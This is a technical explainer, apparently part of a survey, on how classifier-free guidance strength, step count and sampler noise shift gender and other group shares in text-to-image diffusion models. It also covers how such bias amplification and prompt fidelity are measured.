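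Total variation distance compares two sets, such as a teacher's pictures and a student's. With two groups, it equals the difference in the group share. It can't be negative, so random differences between samples push it up, especially when there are many categories. Yin and colleagues simulated two identical models with 11 categories and 64 pictures per set, and the distance averaged 0.197. To correct for this, they draw pairs of random samples from the reference model's pictures and subtract the average distance between the samples in each pair. This reduced the average error to 0.008.

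The corrected distance is good for ranking models but not for deciding whether a model has changed. In simulations where there was no change, its intervals indicated one 56% of the time. To test for a change, Yin and colleagues instead use half the pictures to determine which categories rose and which fell, measure the size of those changes in the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This reduced false alarms to 5.2%. The method detected a true distance of 0.15 in 92% of simulations with 64 pictures per set and in 75% with 32.

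### Older measures of amplification

Measuring amplification against a dataset began with image-labelling models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Men Also Like Shopping* that models trained on gender-skewed data could produce labels with a stronger skew. The distance formula that Seshadri and colleagues applied to Stable Diffusion follows the approach of Zhao and colleagues.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, refined the measure to account for how common each group is in the data overall, as the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains. *DPA* (2024) sets out the formula, which first checks whether a group and a task occur together more often than chance would predict, then counts any strengthening of that link as amplification. Suppose women make up 30% of the people in a dataset and 40% of the authors in it, and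 the model raises their share of authors to 45%. The formula gives 5 points of amplification, because women were already overrepresented among authors. Measuring the distance from an even split would instead give a 5-point reduction in bias.

The measure also distinguishes between predicting the task from the group and predicting the group from the task. When a generator's prompt names an occupation, the relevant direction is the second, predicting gender from occupation.

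### Measuring sexualized content

Prompts that test whether a generator sexualizes women more than men have to name the gender and leave clothing and pose open. Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts for a full-body photo of a man or woman. Some prompts also included one of six races, one of 35 everyday situations (such as riding a bike or holding a book), or both. They used two measures to compare each picture before and after noise optimization.

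The first is an explicit-content classifier, which estimates the probability that a picture belongs to each of four classes: neutral, low, medium and high. Abdel Magid and colleagues reduce this to yes or no, counting a picture as explicit if any class other than neutral is the most probable. The rate of explicit pictures is easy to compare between men and women, but it misses changes in degree. If the probability of "neutral" falls from 90% to 45% and the rest is spread over the other three classes, the picture can still count as not explicit. The rate also stays the same if a picture goes from low to high, because both classes count as explicit.

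Their other measure, the skin-exposure ratio, can register smaller changes. A segmentation program divides the person into regions, and the ratio is

body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair)

with each region measured in pixels. Face skin is left out of the numerator because a close-up portrait would otherwise score high. If body skin goes from 12% to 30% of the visible person as clothing shrinks, the ratio rises from 0.12 to 0.30, even if the classifier still answers "neutral" for both pictures.

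Skin exposure is an imperfect measure of sexualization. A swimmer in an ordinary photograph may have a high ratio, while a sexualized pose in tight clothing may have a low one. Cropping also changes the ratio, and long hair lowers it by adding to the denominator, which could understate exposure for women. The classifier has to judge what counts as explicit, which varies between cultures, and Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that such models may flag some groups' bodies more readily than others'. Comparing each picture with its own starting point removes some of these differences, but it is still worth having people check a sample for each gender.

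### Measuring prompt fidelity

A correction for skew can make group shares more equal by producing images that don't match the prompt. If half the pictures of engineers become pictures of people in a park, the gender balance may improve while the generator gets worse at following the prompt. A test of prompt fidelity should detect this.

The most common test of prompt fidelity is the CLIP score. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into two lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. It is fast and needs no reference pictures, but it can miss details. *Visual question answering based evaluation metrics for text-to-image generation* (2024) compares a picture's scores for an accurate description and for descriptions with wrong words, and finds that the CLIP score doesn't reliably reflect these differences.

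Question-answering scores are more specific. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for evaluating image generators, includes two. For the Davidsonian Scene Graph, a language model turns the prompt into a list of questions, and another model answers them from the image. For "a doctor holding a clipboard", one question might be whether there is a clipboard. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and the score is the model's probability of answering "yes".

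Neither kind of score is a good test of whether a correction overrides what the user asked for. A better test uses a prompt that states an attribute outright. Park and colleagues give the example of "a male art teacher", who must stay male while his ethnicity, age and clothes may vary. The pass rate is the share of images that keep the stated attribute. The tester should run the prompt for each gender, because a correction might preserve "male" and lose "female". If the labeller is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect generator would pass only 95% of the time, so it makes sense to compare the rate before and after the correction instead of expecting 100%.

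Stating an attribute in the prompt also helps check the skew measurement. When Yin and colleagues added a color to their prompts, the measured color difference between the slow and fast models fell by 74 to 90%. If the difference had not changed, the likely cause would have been the labeller or models that did not follow the prompt.

### When the fidelity scorer is biased

The CLIP score can also be higher for images of people who fit the stereotype, which is a bigger problem for this subject. In *Bias Begets Bias* (2024), pictures of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher than pictures of female ones for the prompt "doctor", and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A generator that made only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one.

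Suppose pictures of male doctors score 0.27 on average and pictures of female doctors score 0.25, though all clearly show a doctor. A generator that shows only men scores 0.27. After a correction that makes half the doctors women, it scores 0.26. Only the doctors' gender changed, yet prompt fidelity appears to have fallen. The same bias can make a more stereotyped generator look better at following prompts.

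An effect of this size can matter when comparing corrections. Park and colleagues report that one model's CLIP score fell from 0.275 to 0.262 after their correction. Some or all of that drop could be a real loss of prompt fidelity, but we can't rule out a biased scorer from the average score alone. Switching to a question-answering score may not help, because Abdel Magid and colleagues found occupational gender bias in VQAScore as well as CLIP.

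Testers can avoid this problem by comparing scores before and after the correction separately for men and women. In the doctor example, the men score 0.27 both times. If the women score 0.25 both times, the fall in the average comes entirely from the new mix of people. This comparison requires some pictures of women from before the correction. If the plain prompt produces none, the tester can ask for "a female doctor" and score those pictures against the plain prompt. *Bias Begets Bias* tests a related method that scores subclasses of the prompt, and finds that the result stays roughly constant as the gender ratio changes. Questions about the scene, such as whether the person is wearing a stethoscope, should also be less affected by the person's gender than asking whether the person is a doctor.

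## Why stronger guidance can shift group shares

Guidance makes some pictures more probable, and a group's share is the total probability of its pictures, so changing the guidance scale can change group shares. The basic argument uses only fractions and powers.

### The distribution guidance aims at

Let p(x) be the probability that the null prompt produces picture x. Let p(prompt | x) be the probability that picture x, if it turned up in the training data, would have this prompt as its caption. The second quantity is a prompt-match score. For the prompt "engineer" it is close to zero for a picture of a cat and much higher for someone in a hard hat holding a blueprint. (It is a plain number, unlike the uphill direction that diffusion researchers also call a score.) Guidance aims at

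target probability of x ∝ p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w

where ∝ means "equal after dividing by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1". Researchers call this the tilted distribution. At w = 0 it is the null prompt's distribution, and at w = 1 Bayes' rule turns it into the ordinary distribution of pictures for the prompt. Above 1, it exaggerates differences in match. If one picture matches the prompt twice as well as another, that doubles its relative probability at w = 1, quadruples it at w = 2 and multiplies it by about 181 at w = 7.5.

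The guidance formula comes from taking the logarithm of the target, which turns products into sums and powers into multiples. By Bayes' rule, log p(prompt | x) is log p(x | prompt) − log p(x) plus a constant. The logarithm of the target is therefore log p(x) + w × (log p(x | prompt) − log p(x)), again up to a constant. This has the same pattern as the guidance formula, null-prompt prediction + w × (prompted prediction − null-prompt prediction). *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) rearranges the target as the prompted distribution times (p(x | prompt) / p(x))^(w − 1), which makes it easier to see that guidance drives sampling away from what the null prompt would produce.

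### From pictures to groups

To get the total weight of women in the target, add up p(x) × p(prompt | x)^w over all the pictures of women. This equals the share of women under the null prompt times the average of p(prompt | x)^w among those women. The same goes for men, and dividing one total by the other cancels the constant:

odds at w = null-prompt odds × (average of p(prompt | x)^w among women) / (average of p(prompt | x)^w among men)

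Kim and colleagues derive a general version of this formula for any pair of groups. The odds are the ratio of women to men, so 25% women means odds of 1/3. Odds of 1/3 convert back to a share as (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 25%. Odds are convenient because the null prompt also produces landscapes and cats, which don't affect the ratio of women to men. Likewise, "50% women under the null prompt" means 50% of the people, not 50% of all images.

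In the simplest case, all pictures within each group have the same prompt-match score. The odds of generating a woman rather than a man are then the null-prompt odds times r^w, where r is the women's score divided by the men's.

Suppose women are 50% of the people under the null prompt and 25% for "engineer" at w = 1. The odds fall from 1 to 1/3, so r = 1/3. At w = 2 the odds are 1/9, which is 10% women, and at w = 3 they are 1/27, or 3.6%. At Stable Diffusion 1.5's default of 7.5, about one picture in 3,800 would show a woman.

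Suppose women make up 75% of images under the null prompt and 60% at w = 1. The odds fall from 3 to 1.5, so r = 1/2. At w = 2 the odds are 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, which is 43% women. A modest amount of guidance has made women a minority, although they were the majority under both the null prompt and the unguided prompt.

| Null prompt (w = 0) | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% women | 25% | 10% | 3.6% |
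| 75% women | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 10% women | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The first and last rows both start at 25% at w = 1 but move in opposite directions. Guidance extends whatever change the prompt made to the null prompt's shares, so it favours the majority only when the prompt has moved the shares towards that majority. The share at w = 1 therefore isn't enough to predict which way guidance will move the shares.

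Kim and colleagues tested this with colored handwritten digits, where the digit stands for occupation and red or green for gender. The proportion of red rose evenly from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, averaging 50%. Guidance raised the red share of digits above a crossing point and lowered it for those below. The crossing point was 45%, slightly below the 50% that the simple rule predicts. They then switched to classifier guidance, an older method in which a separate classifier supplies the prompt-match score. They trained one classifier on the original digits and another on digits with the color proportions reversed. With the same diffusion model, the two classifiers moved the color shares in opposite directions. This is strong evidence that the match score sets the direction, whichever group the diffusion model favors.

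The crossing point, where shares stop moving, also gives a rough estimate of the null prompt's shares in a text-to-image model. Kim and colleagues put this point at 61% women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2. They conclude that the null prompts of both models lean female, which would push guided pictures towards men. By the simple formula, with 63% women under the null prompt, an occupation that is evenly split at w = 1 would have 37% women at w = 2. A tester could check the null prompt's lean more directly by generating pictures at w = 0 and counting the women and men, though many of those pictures may show no people.

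### When the shares do not move

Kim and colleagues prove that the tilted distribution keeps its group shares at every guidance scale if the prompt-match score has the same distribution in each group. This means that images of women and images of men are equally likely to score above 0.1, or above any other threshold. The condition must hold at each noise level, because the sampler uses a noisy version of the score at every step. They call this condition Strong Demographic Parity, a term from earlier work on fair classifiers.

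If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so do the scores raised to the power w. The two averages in the odds formula are therefore equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds stay at the null-prompt odds for any w.

This condition must also hold at w = 1, so an occupation can meet it only if its unguided share equals the null prompt's share. For example, an engineer prompt that gives 25% women can't meet it when the null prompt gives 50%. Kim and colleagues' practical correction, which adjusts the null prompt for each occupation, only approximates the condition.

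Stronger guidance can shift group shares even when they are the same at w = 0 and w = 1. Matching shares at those two settings show that the two groups have the same average score, but one group's scores could be more spread out. Raising the scores to a higher power then increases the share of the group with more very high scores.

### Why the simple case can mislead

Giving everyone in a group the same score is unrealistic. Most of the women and most of the men the null prompt produces aren't engineers, so scores vary widely within both groups. The table compares three invented cases, all with 50% women under the null prompt.

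| Scores among women | Scores among men | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.1 | All 0.3 | 25% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 for a tenth, 0 for the rest | 0.3 for three tenths, 0 for the rest | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| All 0.2 | 0.1 for half, 0.3 for half | 50% | 44% | 36% |

The top row repeats the simple case. In the middle row, fewer women than men look like engineers, but those who do match the prompt just as well as the men who do. Raising 0.3 to a higher power shrinks both groups' contributions by the same factor, so the share of women stays at 25%. In the bottom row, women and men have the same average score, but the share of women still shifts because half the men have the highest score and no women do.

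At a high w, each group's share depends mostly on its best-matching pictures. If the best pictures of women match the prompt as well as the best pictures of men, the odds of getting a woman rather than a man eventually level off as w rises. If showing a man in itself improves a picture's match with "engineer", as it could when most training pictures with that caption show men, the share of women keeps falling. Real prompts probably combine both effects, which would make the shift smaller than if every picture in a group had the same match score.

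The measured shifts look smaller than the simple formula predicts. When Kim and colleagues varied w between 1 and 5 on FLUX.2, the share of women varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across occupations. Over the same range, the formula gives drops from 25% to 0.4% and from 60% to 9% in the two worked examples. This is a loose comparison, since the average includes occupations where the share was already close to 0% or 100% and had little room to change.

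### What guided sampling actually produces

Guided samples don't exactly follow the tilted distribution discussed so far. A sampler starts from noise, so drawing from the tilted distribution would require using noisy versions of that distribution. Guidance instead tilts noisy versions of the null and prompted distributions. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that this doesn't produce samples from the tilted distribution.

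The order of adding noise and tilting matters because adding noise averages the probabilities of neighbouring pictures, while tilting raises probabilities to powers. For example, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, which squares to 4, but squaring first gives 1 and 9, which average to 5.

The mismatch also occurs in generators that hide and fill in pieces of the data instead of adding noise. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) works through an example in which the samples depart from the tilted distribution at every scale above w = 1. The mismatch limits the equal-scores result too. Kim and colleagues prove that the condition fixes the shares of actual samples only in an idealized setting, where the data follow a bell curve and the match score has a particularly simple form.

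**Guidance can move samples even when the tilted distribution stays the same.** Chidambaram and colleagues consider two classes of data that don't overlap, so every point matches its own class perfectly and the other not at all. The tilted distribution is then the same at every w, as in the middle row of the table above. Yet guided samples crowd towards the edge of the chosen class that is farthest from the other class. For two classes on a line, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the probability of a sample landing near this edge approaches 1 as w rises. They also show that if the network's predictions have any error, a large enough w can send samples outside the data. The sampling path goes beyond the edge before coming back, and an error there can stop it from returning.

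Guidance could therefore favour people who look least like the other pictures the model makes from the null prompt, even when everyone in the class fits the prompt equally well. But Chidambaram and colleagues' example has only two classes on a line, which is much simpler than a text-to-image model. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) analyses many classes in many dimensions and finds that samples crowd to the edge only for classes on the outer surface of the data. Both classes in the simpler example are on that surface.

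**The effect of guidance also depends on the sampler.** Without guidance, a deterministic sampler and one that adds fresh noise at each step produce the same distribution if the steps are small enough. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) show that the two samplers produce different distributions with guidance, using an example simple enough to solve exactly. Each picture in the example is a single number. The numbers follow a bell curve with variance 2 for the null prompt, and a narrower one with variance 1 and the same centre for the actual prompt.

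The table gives the variance at w = 3, calculated from their formulas. To connect variance to group shares, it also gives the share of pictures more than 1 unit from the centre, which serve as an invented minority group.

| | Variance | Minority share |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance (w = 1) | 1 | 32% |
| Tilted distribution, w = 3 | 0.50 | 16% |
| Sampler with added noise (DDPM), w = 3 | 0.39 | 11% |
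| Deterministic sampler (DDIM), w = 3 | 0.25 | 5% |

Here both samplers shrink the minority's share more than the tilted distribution does. So the mismatch between samples and target doesn't necessarily soften the effect of guidance, and may make it worse. Comparing two samplers at a high guidance scale therefore partly measures how each one responds to guidance.

Bradley and Nakkiran also explain why the tilted distribution remains a useful guide. With added noise and very small steps, each guided step is equivalent to an ordinary denoising step for the prompt, with no extra guidance, plus a correction towards the tilted distribution at the current noise level. The correction uses a scale of 2w − 1, so at w = 7.5 its target is the distribution for w = 14. The target changes at every step, and a single correction never fully reaches it.

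**Pictures that match the prompt equally well can get unequal shares.** *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* gives an exact formula for the distribution of samples under deterministic sampling. The formula multiplies the tilted distribution by a penalty that depends on how strongly the prompted and null-prompt predictions disagreed along the path to each picture. The penalty's exponent contains the factor w(w − 1), which rises from 6 at guidance strength w = 3 to 72 at w = 9.

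The paper checks the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle. The null prompt makes all ten equally likely, and the prompt gives four neighbouring points twice the weight of the other six. The tilted distribution gives those four equal probability at every w, but guided sampling produced them unevenly. At w = 3, the least common of the four received 67% as many samples as the most common. By w = 9 this had fallen to 10%, and the outer two of the four had nearly vanished. The predicted and sampled distributions differed by about 1 to 2%, so the unevenness was not just numerical error.

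If each point were a group of people, two of the four groups that fit the prompt equally well would have almost disappeared. The middle two remained, and they are furthest from the six points that the prompt disfavours. That fits Chidambaram and colleagues' finding, although the middle two are also closest to the average of the favoured four.

**Much of the shift in group shares happens early.** Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, study prompts with several distinct kinds of picture, which they call modes. Early on, when the picture is nearly all noise, the prediction reflects only the weighted average of the modes, and guidance pulls every sample more strongly towards that average. As the modes separate, each sample goes to the mode it is already in position to reach. A less common mode keeps its own region of starting points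 at any guidance strength w, but the early pull has left few samples there. In the final steps, guidance draws samples within each mode closer together, which reduces variety without changing the shares.

With men as the more common mode, the average is closer to men, so women would lose most of their share under early guidance. This agrees with the lesson from the tilted distribution, because in the case Jin and colleagues analyse, the prompt's majority is also the group that the prompt has moved towards. Their null distribution is a single bell curve centred between two equally distant modes, so it favours neither group. A null prompt that leaned heavily towards men would be a different case, which their theorems don't cover.

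In their supporting experiments, which used prompts such as one for a clean bathroom, strong early guidance produced mostly similar layouts with large windows, while weak early guidance gave more varied rooms. The circle test also supports the idea that early guidance reduces variety. At w = 9, the rarest favoured point appeared 81% as often as the most common one when a schedule moved guidance away from the noisiest steps, compared with 10% otherwise.

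**Guidance can make an even split uneven, within limits.** *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) exactly solves a case with several modes, again with a single bell curve for the null prompt. Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each mode. It also concentrates samples around the picture the guided sampler would make if its starting noise were zero everywhere. This concentration stays within a fixed limit however high w goes, so the other modes need not disappear.

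They tested the direction on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts that gave a nearly even split at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colors. They removed only the coarse part of the noise, which determines the overall layout, because real models often produce a badly distorted picture from zero noise. They generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at different guidance scales. As w rose, more of the pictures matched the mode of the zero-noise picture, but some still matched the other mode even at high scales.

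Pfrommer and colleagues modeled the null distribution as a single bell curve because unprompted pictures tend to be poor, which suggests that the network represents that distribution crudely. Under this model, the null prompt cannot have its own group shares, which are central to Kim and colleagues' explanation. Kim and colleagues have more direct evidence on gender, since changing the null prompt moved the crossing point in their experiments. But the two mechanisms could operate together. To find out, a tester could choose occupations that are evenly split at w = 1, make a near-zero-noise picture for each, and see whether the gender in that picture or the null prompt's shares better predicts which gender's share grows as guidance increases.

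## Experiments on guidance strength, step count and added noise

To tell whether a setting amplifies the skew in the training data, researchers need to know how skewed the data were, so Roos and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small models that they trained themselves. In their simplest dataset, Biased MNIST, each handwritten digit is assigned a background color. In a typical version, 90% of the pictures of a digit have its assigned color and the rest have another digit's color. A model trained on this dataset takes a digit as its prompt, and its stereotype-matching share is the fraction of its pictures that have the assigned color. A program can label the color almost without error.

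Roos and colleagues' second dataset, BFFHQ, contains photographs of faces. Nearly all the young people in it are women and nearly all the old people are men, so the prompts specify age but not gender. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a single prompt, for a portrait photo of a lawyer. They didn't estimate a training baseline for that prompt, so this test can only show differences between settings.

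### Guidance against a known baseline

In models trained on images of two digits, one mostly red and the other mostly green, the stereotype-matching share rose with the guidance scale, from below the training data's share at low scales to above it at high scales. The same trained network could therefore reduce or amplify the skew in its data, depending on the guidance scale the user chooses.

The share sometimes starts below the baseline, so an unguided model doesn't always match its training data. Kim and colleagues did find a close match with their own colored digits, where the shares at w = 1 differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points. Roos and colleagues saw the reduction when they combined low guidance with few steps, so numerical error may explain the difference.

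Roos and colleagues hypothesize that strong guidance pulls pictures towards the average for the prompt, which usually resembles the majority. The two-digit models can't be used to distinguish this from the previous section's explanation, that guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from the null prompt, because both predict more red for the mostly red digit. Most pictures of that digit are red, compared with half of all pictures, so red is both in the majority and made more likely by the label.

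A model of all ten digits is a better test. At w = 13, the digits zero to five kept their assigned colors, six to eight often lost theirs, and nine lost its grey background entirely. Since 90% of the nines in the training data had grey backgrounds, a pull towards the average nine should have kept them grey. Roos and colleagues point out that grey lies at the center of the range of colors, while the colors of zero to five lie at its corners. They suggest that guidance pushes pictures away from the average of all ten colors, which is close to grey.

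The simple odds formula fails here too. Grey makes up about 10% of all the training pictures and 90% of the nines, so the formula predicts even more grey nines under guidance. The result is an exception to the idea that guidance favors the majority, and it fits better with the theoretical finding that guided samples crowd towards the outer edge of the data. Numerical error could also have played a part, because the sampler took only 12 steps at a very high guidance scale.

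The face results are harder to interpret because the paper gives two figures for the skew in BFFHQ. It is 95% in the text and one graph, but 99.5% in the graph of guidance scales. If 97% of the generated faces fit the stereotype, the model has amplified the skew if the baseline is 95%, but reduced it if the baseline is 99.5%. From a baseline of 99.5%, the skew could also rise by only half a percentage point, which is less than the error rate of many gender classifiers. The faces show that skew rises with guidance, but the digits are much better evidence that it can exceed the skew in the data.

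### More steps, fewer women lawyers

For the lawyer prompt, Roos and colleagues varied the number of steps from 6 to 250, using a deterministic sampler. The share of pictures showing men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. The difference is less than 4 points, but it reduces the share showing women from about one picture in 20 to one in 77.

They also scored the pictures with HPSv2, a reward model. As the number of steps increased, the score rose at first and then levelled off, while the men's share kept rising.

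Chance is unlikely to explain the trend. There were 5,990 usable pictures at 6 steps and 673 at 250. If those settings gave the lowest and highest shares, the 95% intervals are roughly 94.3–95.5% and 97.5–99.4%. Labelling error is a more serious concern, because pictures made in very few steps are cruder, and a program that mislabelled more men as women in crude pictures would produce the same trend. However, Roos and colleagues added noise to the BFFHQ photographs and found that their program still labelled gender reliably, and the rise continued after the quality score had levelled off. Repeating the experiment with more prompts would be useful.

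The ten-digit models show a similar trend, with less skew than the data when they use few steps and more when they use many. Roos and colleagues say that the number of steps alone moved the stereotype-matching share from 46% to 74% in one experiment. But the graph they cite gives the skew in the data as 99.5%, which would rule out the amplification they describe. The 46% and 74% figures would make more sense for a dataset with 70% skew, which they use elsewhere in the paper.

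Changing the number of steps sometimes had little or no effect. It did not amplify the skew in BFFHQ with the original sampler, which takes many more steps. The share in the digit models was almost the same at every step count with deterministic samplers.

### When fresh noise matters

The sampler that Roos and colleagues used for the digits lets the user choose how much fresh noise to add and at which noise levels. These levels run from 80, where the picture is almost pure noise, down to 0.

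Adding more fresh noise made the digits more skewed. Noise added at levels above 40 or below 5 had almost no effect, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the levels between. Roos and colleagues suggest that the color is not yet set above level 40 and is already set by level 5. When they looked at unfinished pictures, they could often guess the final color from about level 15.

The window probably differs for other attributes, because background color is one of the first things to appear in these pictures and a person's apparent gender may depend on later details. Roos and colleagues didn't repeat this test on faces.

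Fresh noise increased skew, although they had hypothesized that departures from the deterministic path would reduce it by producing more rare pictures. They suggest that noise makes a picture jump from one path to another, that more steps mean more jumps, and that each jump will probably land on a path to the majority because most paths lead there.

This explanation is incomplete, because pictures on minority paths can be more likely to jump than pictures on majority paths without changing the majority's share. Suppose 90 of 100 pictures are on majority paths. If each of those has a 1% chance of jumping to a minority path, and each of the other ten has a 9% chance of jumping to a majority path, then on average 0.9 of a picture moves in each direction and the majority stays at 90%. Fresh noise keeps this balance if the network is exact and the steps are small enough. Amplification therefore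 requires some error that upsets the balance, and the paper doesn't identify one.

The jumps also can't explain the result for lawyers, because that sampler added no fresh noise. For cases like this, Roos and colleagues hypothesize that with few steps, early numerical errors push a picture off its path, and later steps turn it into a plausible picture again, sometimes a rare one. If so, the number of steps should also have mattered in the digit models with deterministic sampling, but it didn't. Roos and colleagues limit that negative result to small models without explaining why size would matter.

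Guidance might account for the difference. At least one of the deterministic digit tests used no guidance, while Stable Diffusion normally uses strong guidance. Strong guidance could bend the sampling path and make long steps less accurate. Repeating the lawyer experiment at w = 1 would test this. If the number of steps no longer mattered, guidance would be the likely cause.

Roos and colleagues argue that using a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model has learned. If so, the extra women at 6 steps come from numerical error, and testers should use many steps to isolate the base model. To find out what users see, testers should use as many steps as users do.

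### Guidance in full-sized generators

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary guidance on three text-to-image models. They used 33 occupations and the four prompt wordings from the LAION comparison by Seshadri and colleagues. For each occupation and wording, they made three batches of 100 pictures at each of five guidance scales, for a total of about 198,000 pictures per model. They used CLIP to label apparent gender and discarded pictures with no detected person or a confidence below 70%.

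The range below is the highest share of women across the five scales minus the lowest, averaged over occupations and wordings. The two Stable Diffusion ranges come from an earlier version of the paper. The crossing point is the share of women at which more guidance has no effect on average.

| Model | Guidance scales | Average range | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 9.0 points | Below 50% women |
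| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 9.6 points | 61% women |
| FLUX.2 | 1 to 5 | 15.9 points | 63% women |

Only the FLUX.2 sweep starts at w = 1, so the ranges don't show that FLUX.2 is more sensitive to guidance than the other two models. Kim and colleagues left out the lowest scales for the older models because the pictures were poor. A sweep that starts at 2.5 may miss most of the change. In the colored digits, about two thirds of the total shift took place between the two lowest scales, and the odds formula can give a similar pattern.

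The paper also tested classifier guidance on CelebA. As guidance strength (w) changed, the women's share varied by 20.6 points for "smiling" and 39.2 points for "blond hair". Part of this variation is probably not distortion, because the sweep in the earlier version of the paper starts at w = 0, where the model ignores the condition. Women make up 58% of CelebA and a larger majority of its blond people, so even a perfect model would show more women once it took hair color into account. Starting the sweep at w = 1 would measure guidance bias more fairly.

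### Why the shift favored men

Kim and colleagues also checked whether guidance increases the share of an occupation's real-world majority gender. They had US workforce figures for 25 of the occupations, 13 with a male majority and 12 with a female majority. Across combinations of occupation and wording, guidance raised the majority gender's share in 96.2% of the male-majority cases but only 39.6% of the female-majority cases.

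They attribute this to the female lean of the null prompts in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. Because the crossing points are above 60%, guidance increases the share of women only when they are already a fairly large majority, but it can increase the share of men even when men are a minority.

To test this, Kim and colleagues shifted the null prompt towards men and changed nothing else in the model. The asymmetry shrank and the crossing point moved back towards 50%. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the supposed cause and saw the predicted effect. The result may also help explain why Girrbach and colleagues found that newer models exaggerated male majorities more consistently than female ones.

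The 39.6% figure is harder to interpret than the crossing points, which don't depend on workforce figures. Photographers and professors count as female-majority occupations, although women make up only 50.7% and 52.3% of them. If a model shows mostly male professors at low guidance and even more men at higher guidance, that counts as a failure to raise the real-world majority's share, whatever the null prompt produces. Writers, authors and poets also share a single workforce figure, so they are not three independent classifications.

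It is unclear why the null prompts lean female, because the developers haven't published the training data or methods. Kim and colleagues suggest this could be a side effect of efforts to balance the data. If so, adding women to the training pictures overall could reduce the number of women in guided pictures of some occupations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the crossing point is on the male side and the pattern is noisier. Kim and colleagues think this may be due to male-leaning data, several rounds of further training, and the missing low guidance scales.

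The direction can also differ between wordings of the same prompt. Some neutral prompts for doctors fell on opposite sides of the crossing point, so guidance increased the women's share for one wording and reduced it for another. Across occupations and wordings, the share at the lowest guidance scale strongly predicted the share at the highest, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.96. Much of this is expected, because a nurse prompt will show more women than a mechanic prompt at any scale. But plotting the two shares against each other lets a tester find the crossing point and see which way each prompt is likely to move.

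With more than two groups, knowing which is largest helps even less in predicting how guidance will change each group's share. Kim and colleagues labelled race in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures using four categories. As guidance increased, the largest group's share grew and a smaller group's shrank for "author", but the reverse happened for "singer" and "scientist". For "photographer", two groups' shares grew. Pictures of some occupations also moved closer to an equal split of men and women.

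### What a test at one setting can miss

Studies often use one guidance scale per model. *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used 6 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for Stable Diffusion 3 unless it stated otherwise, while Kim and colleagues list defaults of 7.5 and 7.0. Two audits of the same model could therefore disagree because they used different scales. The same paper also found that the starting noises that lead to the less common group cluster in regions. With a deterministic sampler, a fall in that group's share means that those regions have shrunk, so a map of them at one scale may not hold at another.

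Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose judging a generator by its worst result across a set of guidance scales. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three prompts and measured CLIP's average probability that the person looks male. This was consistently high for lawyers, low for librarians and near 0.5 for scientists in lab coats and goggles. The study comes closest to finding no effect of guidance, since occupation mattered much more than scale. However, three prompts are too few to contradict Kim and colleagues, and the results for lawyers and librarians had little room to become more skewed.

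Reporting the worst of several results requires a wider margin of error, because the worst one may be partly bad luck. Rahman and colleagues use

margin = √(ln(2K / α) / 2N)

where K is the number of scales, N is the number of pictures at each scale, and α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 pictures per scale and α = 0.10, the margin is 0.039 for one scale and 0.050 for eight. Testing more scales costs computing time but very little precision.

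The test allowed a gap of up to 0.10 from an even score. The interval for the worst gap was 0.37 to 0.47 for lawyers and started at 0.41 for librarians, so both occupations failed. For scientists it was 0.07 to 0.17, which includes the 0.10 limit, so the result was inconclusive.

These samples came from a small network trained to predict how the score changes during generation. It took 0.26 seconds per sample, compared with 5.0 for the full generator. Its predictions were within the expected sampling variation for 18 of 24 combinations of prompt and scale. The margin doesn't include the network's own errors, which could matter for a close result like the one for scientists. The network also saves little time in a single audit, because Rahman and colleagues first ran the full generator 7,600 times per prompt to train and check it, while testing eight scales directly would take 8,000 runs.

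The experiments also differ in what they can say about amplification:

| Experiment | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Colored digits, guidance and steps | Training data of known composition |
| BFFHQ faces | Training data, with two conflicting figures |
| Lawyers in Stable Diffusion 2.1 | The same model at other step counts |
| Occupations in FLUX.2 | The same model without extra guidance |
| Occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 | The same model at its lowest tested scale |
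| Lawyers, librarians and scientists in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | An even score |

Only the experiments on small models clearly show that guidance can push skew beyond that of the training data. The FLUX.2 results show that guidance changes group shares in a full-sized generator, but its training data aren't public, so the two can't be compared. A tester could make this comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.5 by generating pictures at w = 1 and w = 7.5 and checking both sets against the matched LAION baseline.

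An audit should test guidance at w = 1, one or two values just above it, the default, and the highest value that users can choose. A test at only 5, 7.5 and 10 might show almost no change and make guidance look harmless, when most of the shift has already happened below 5.

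## What distillation does to group shares

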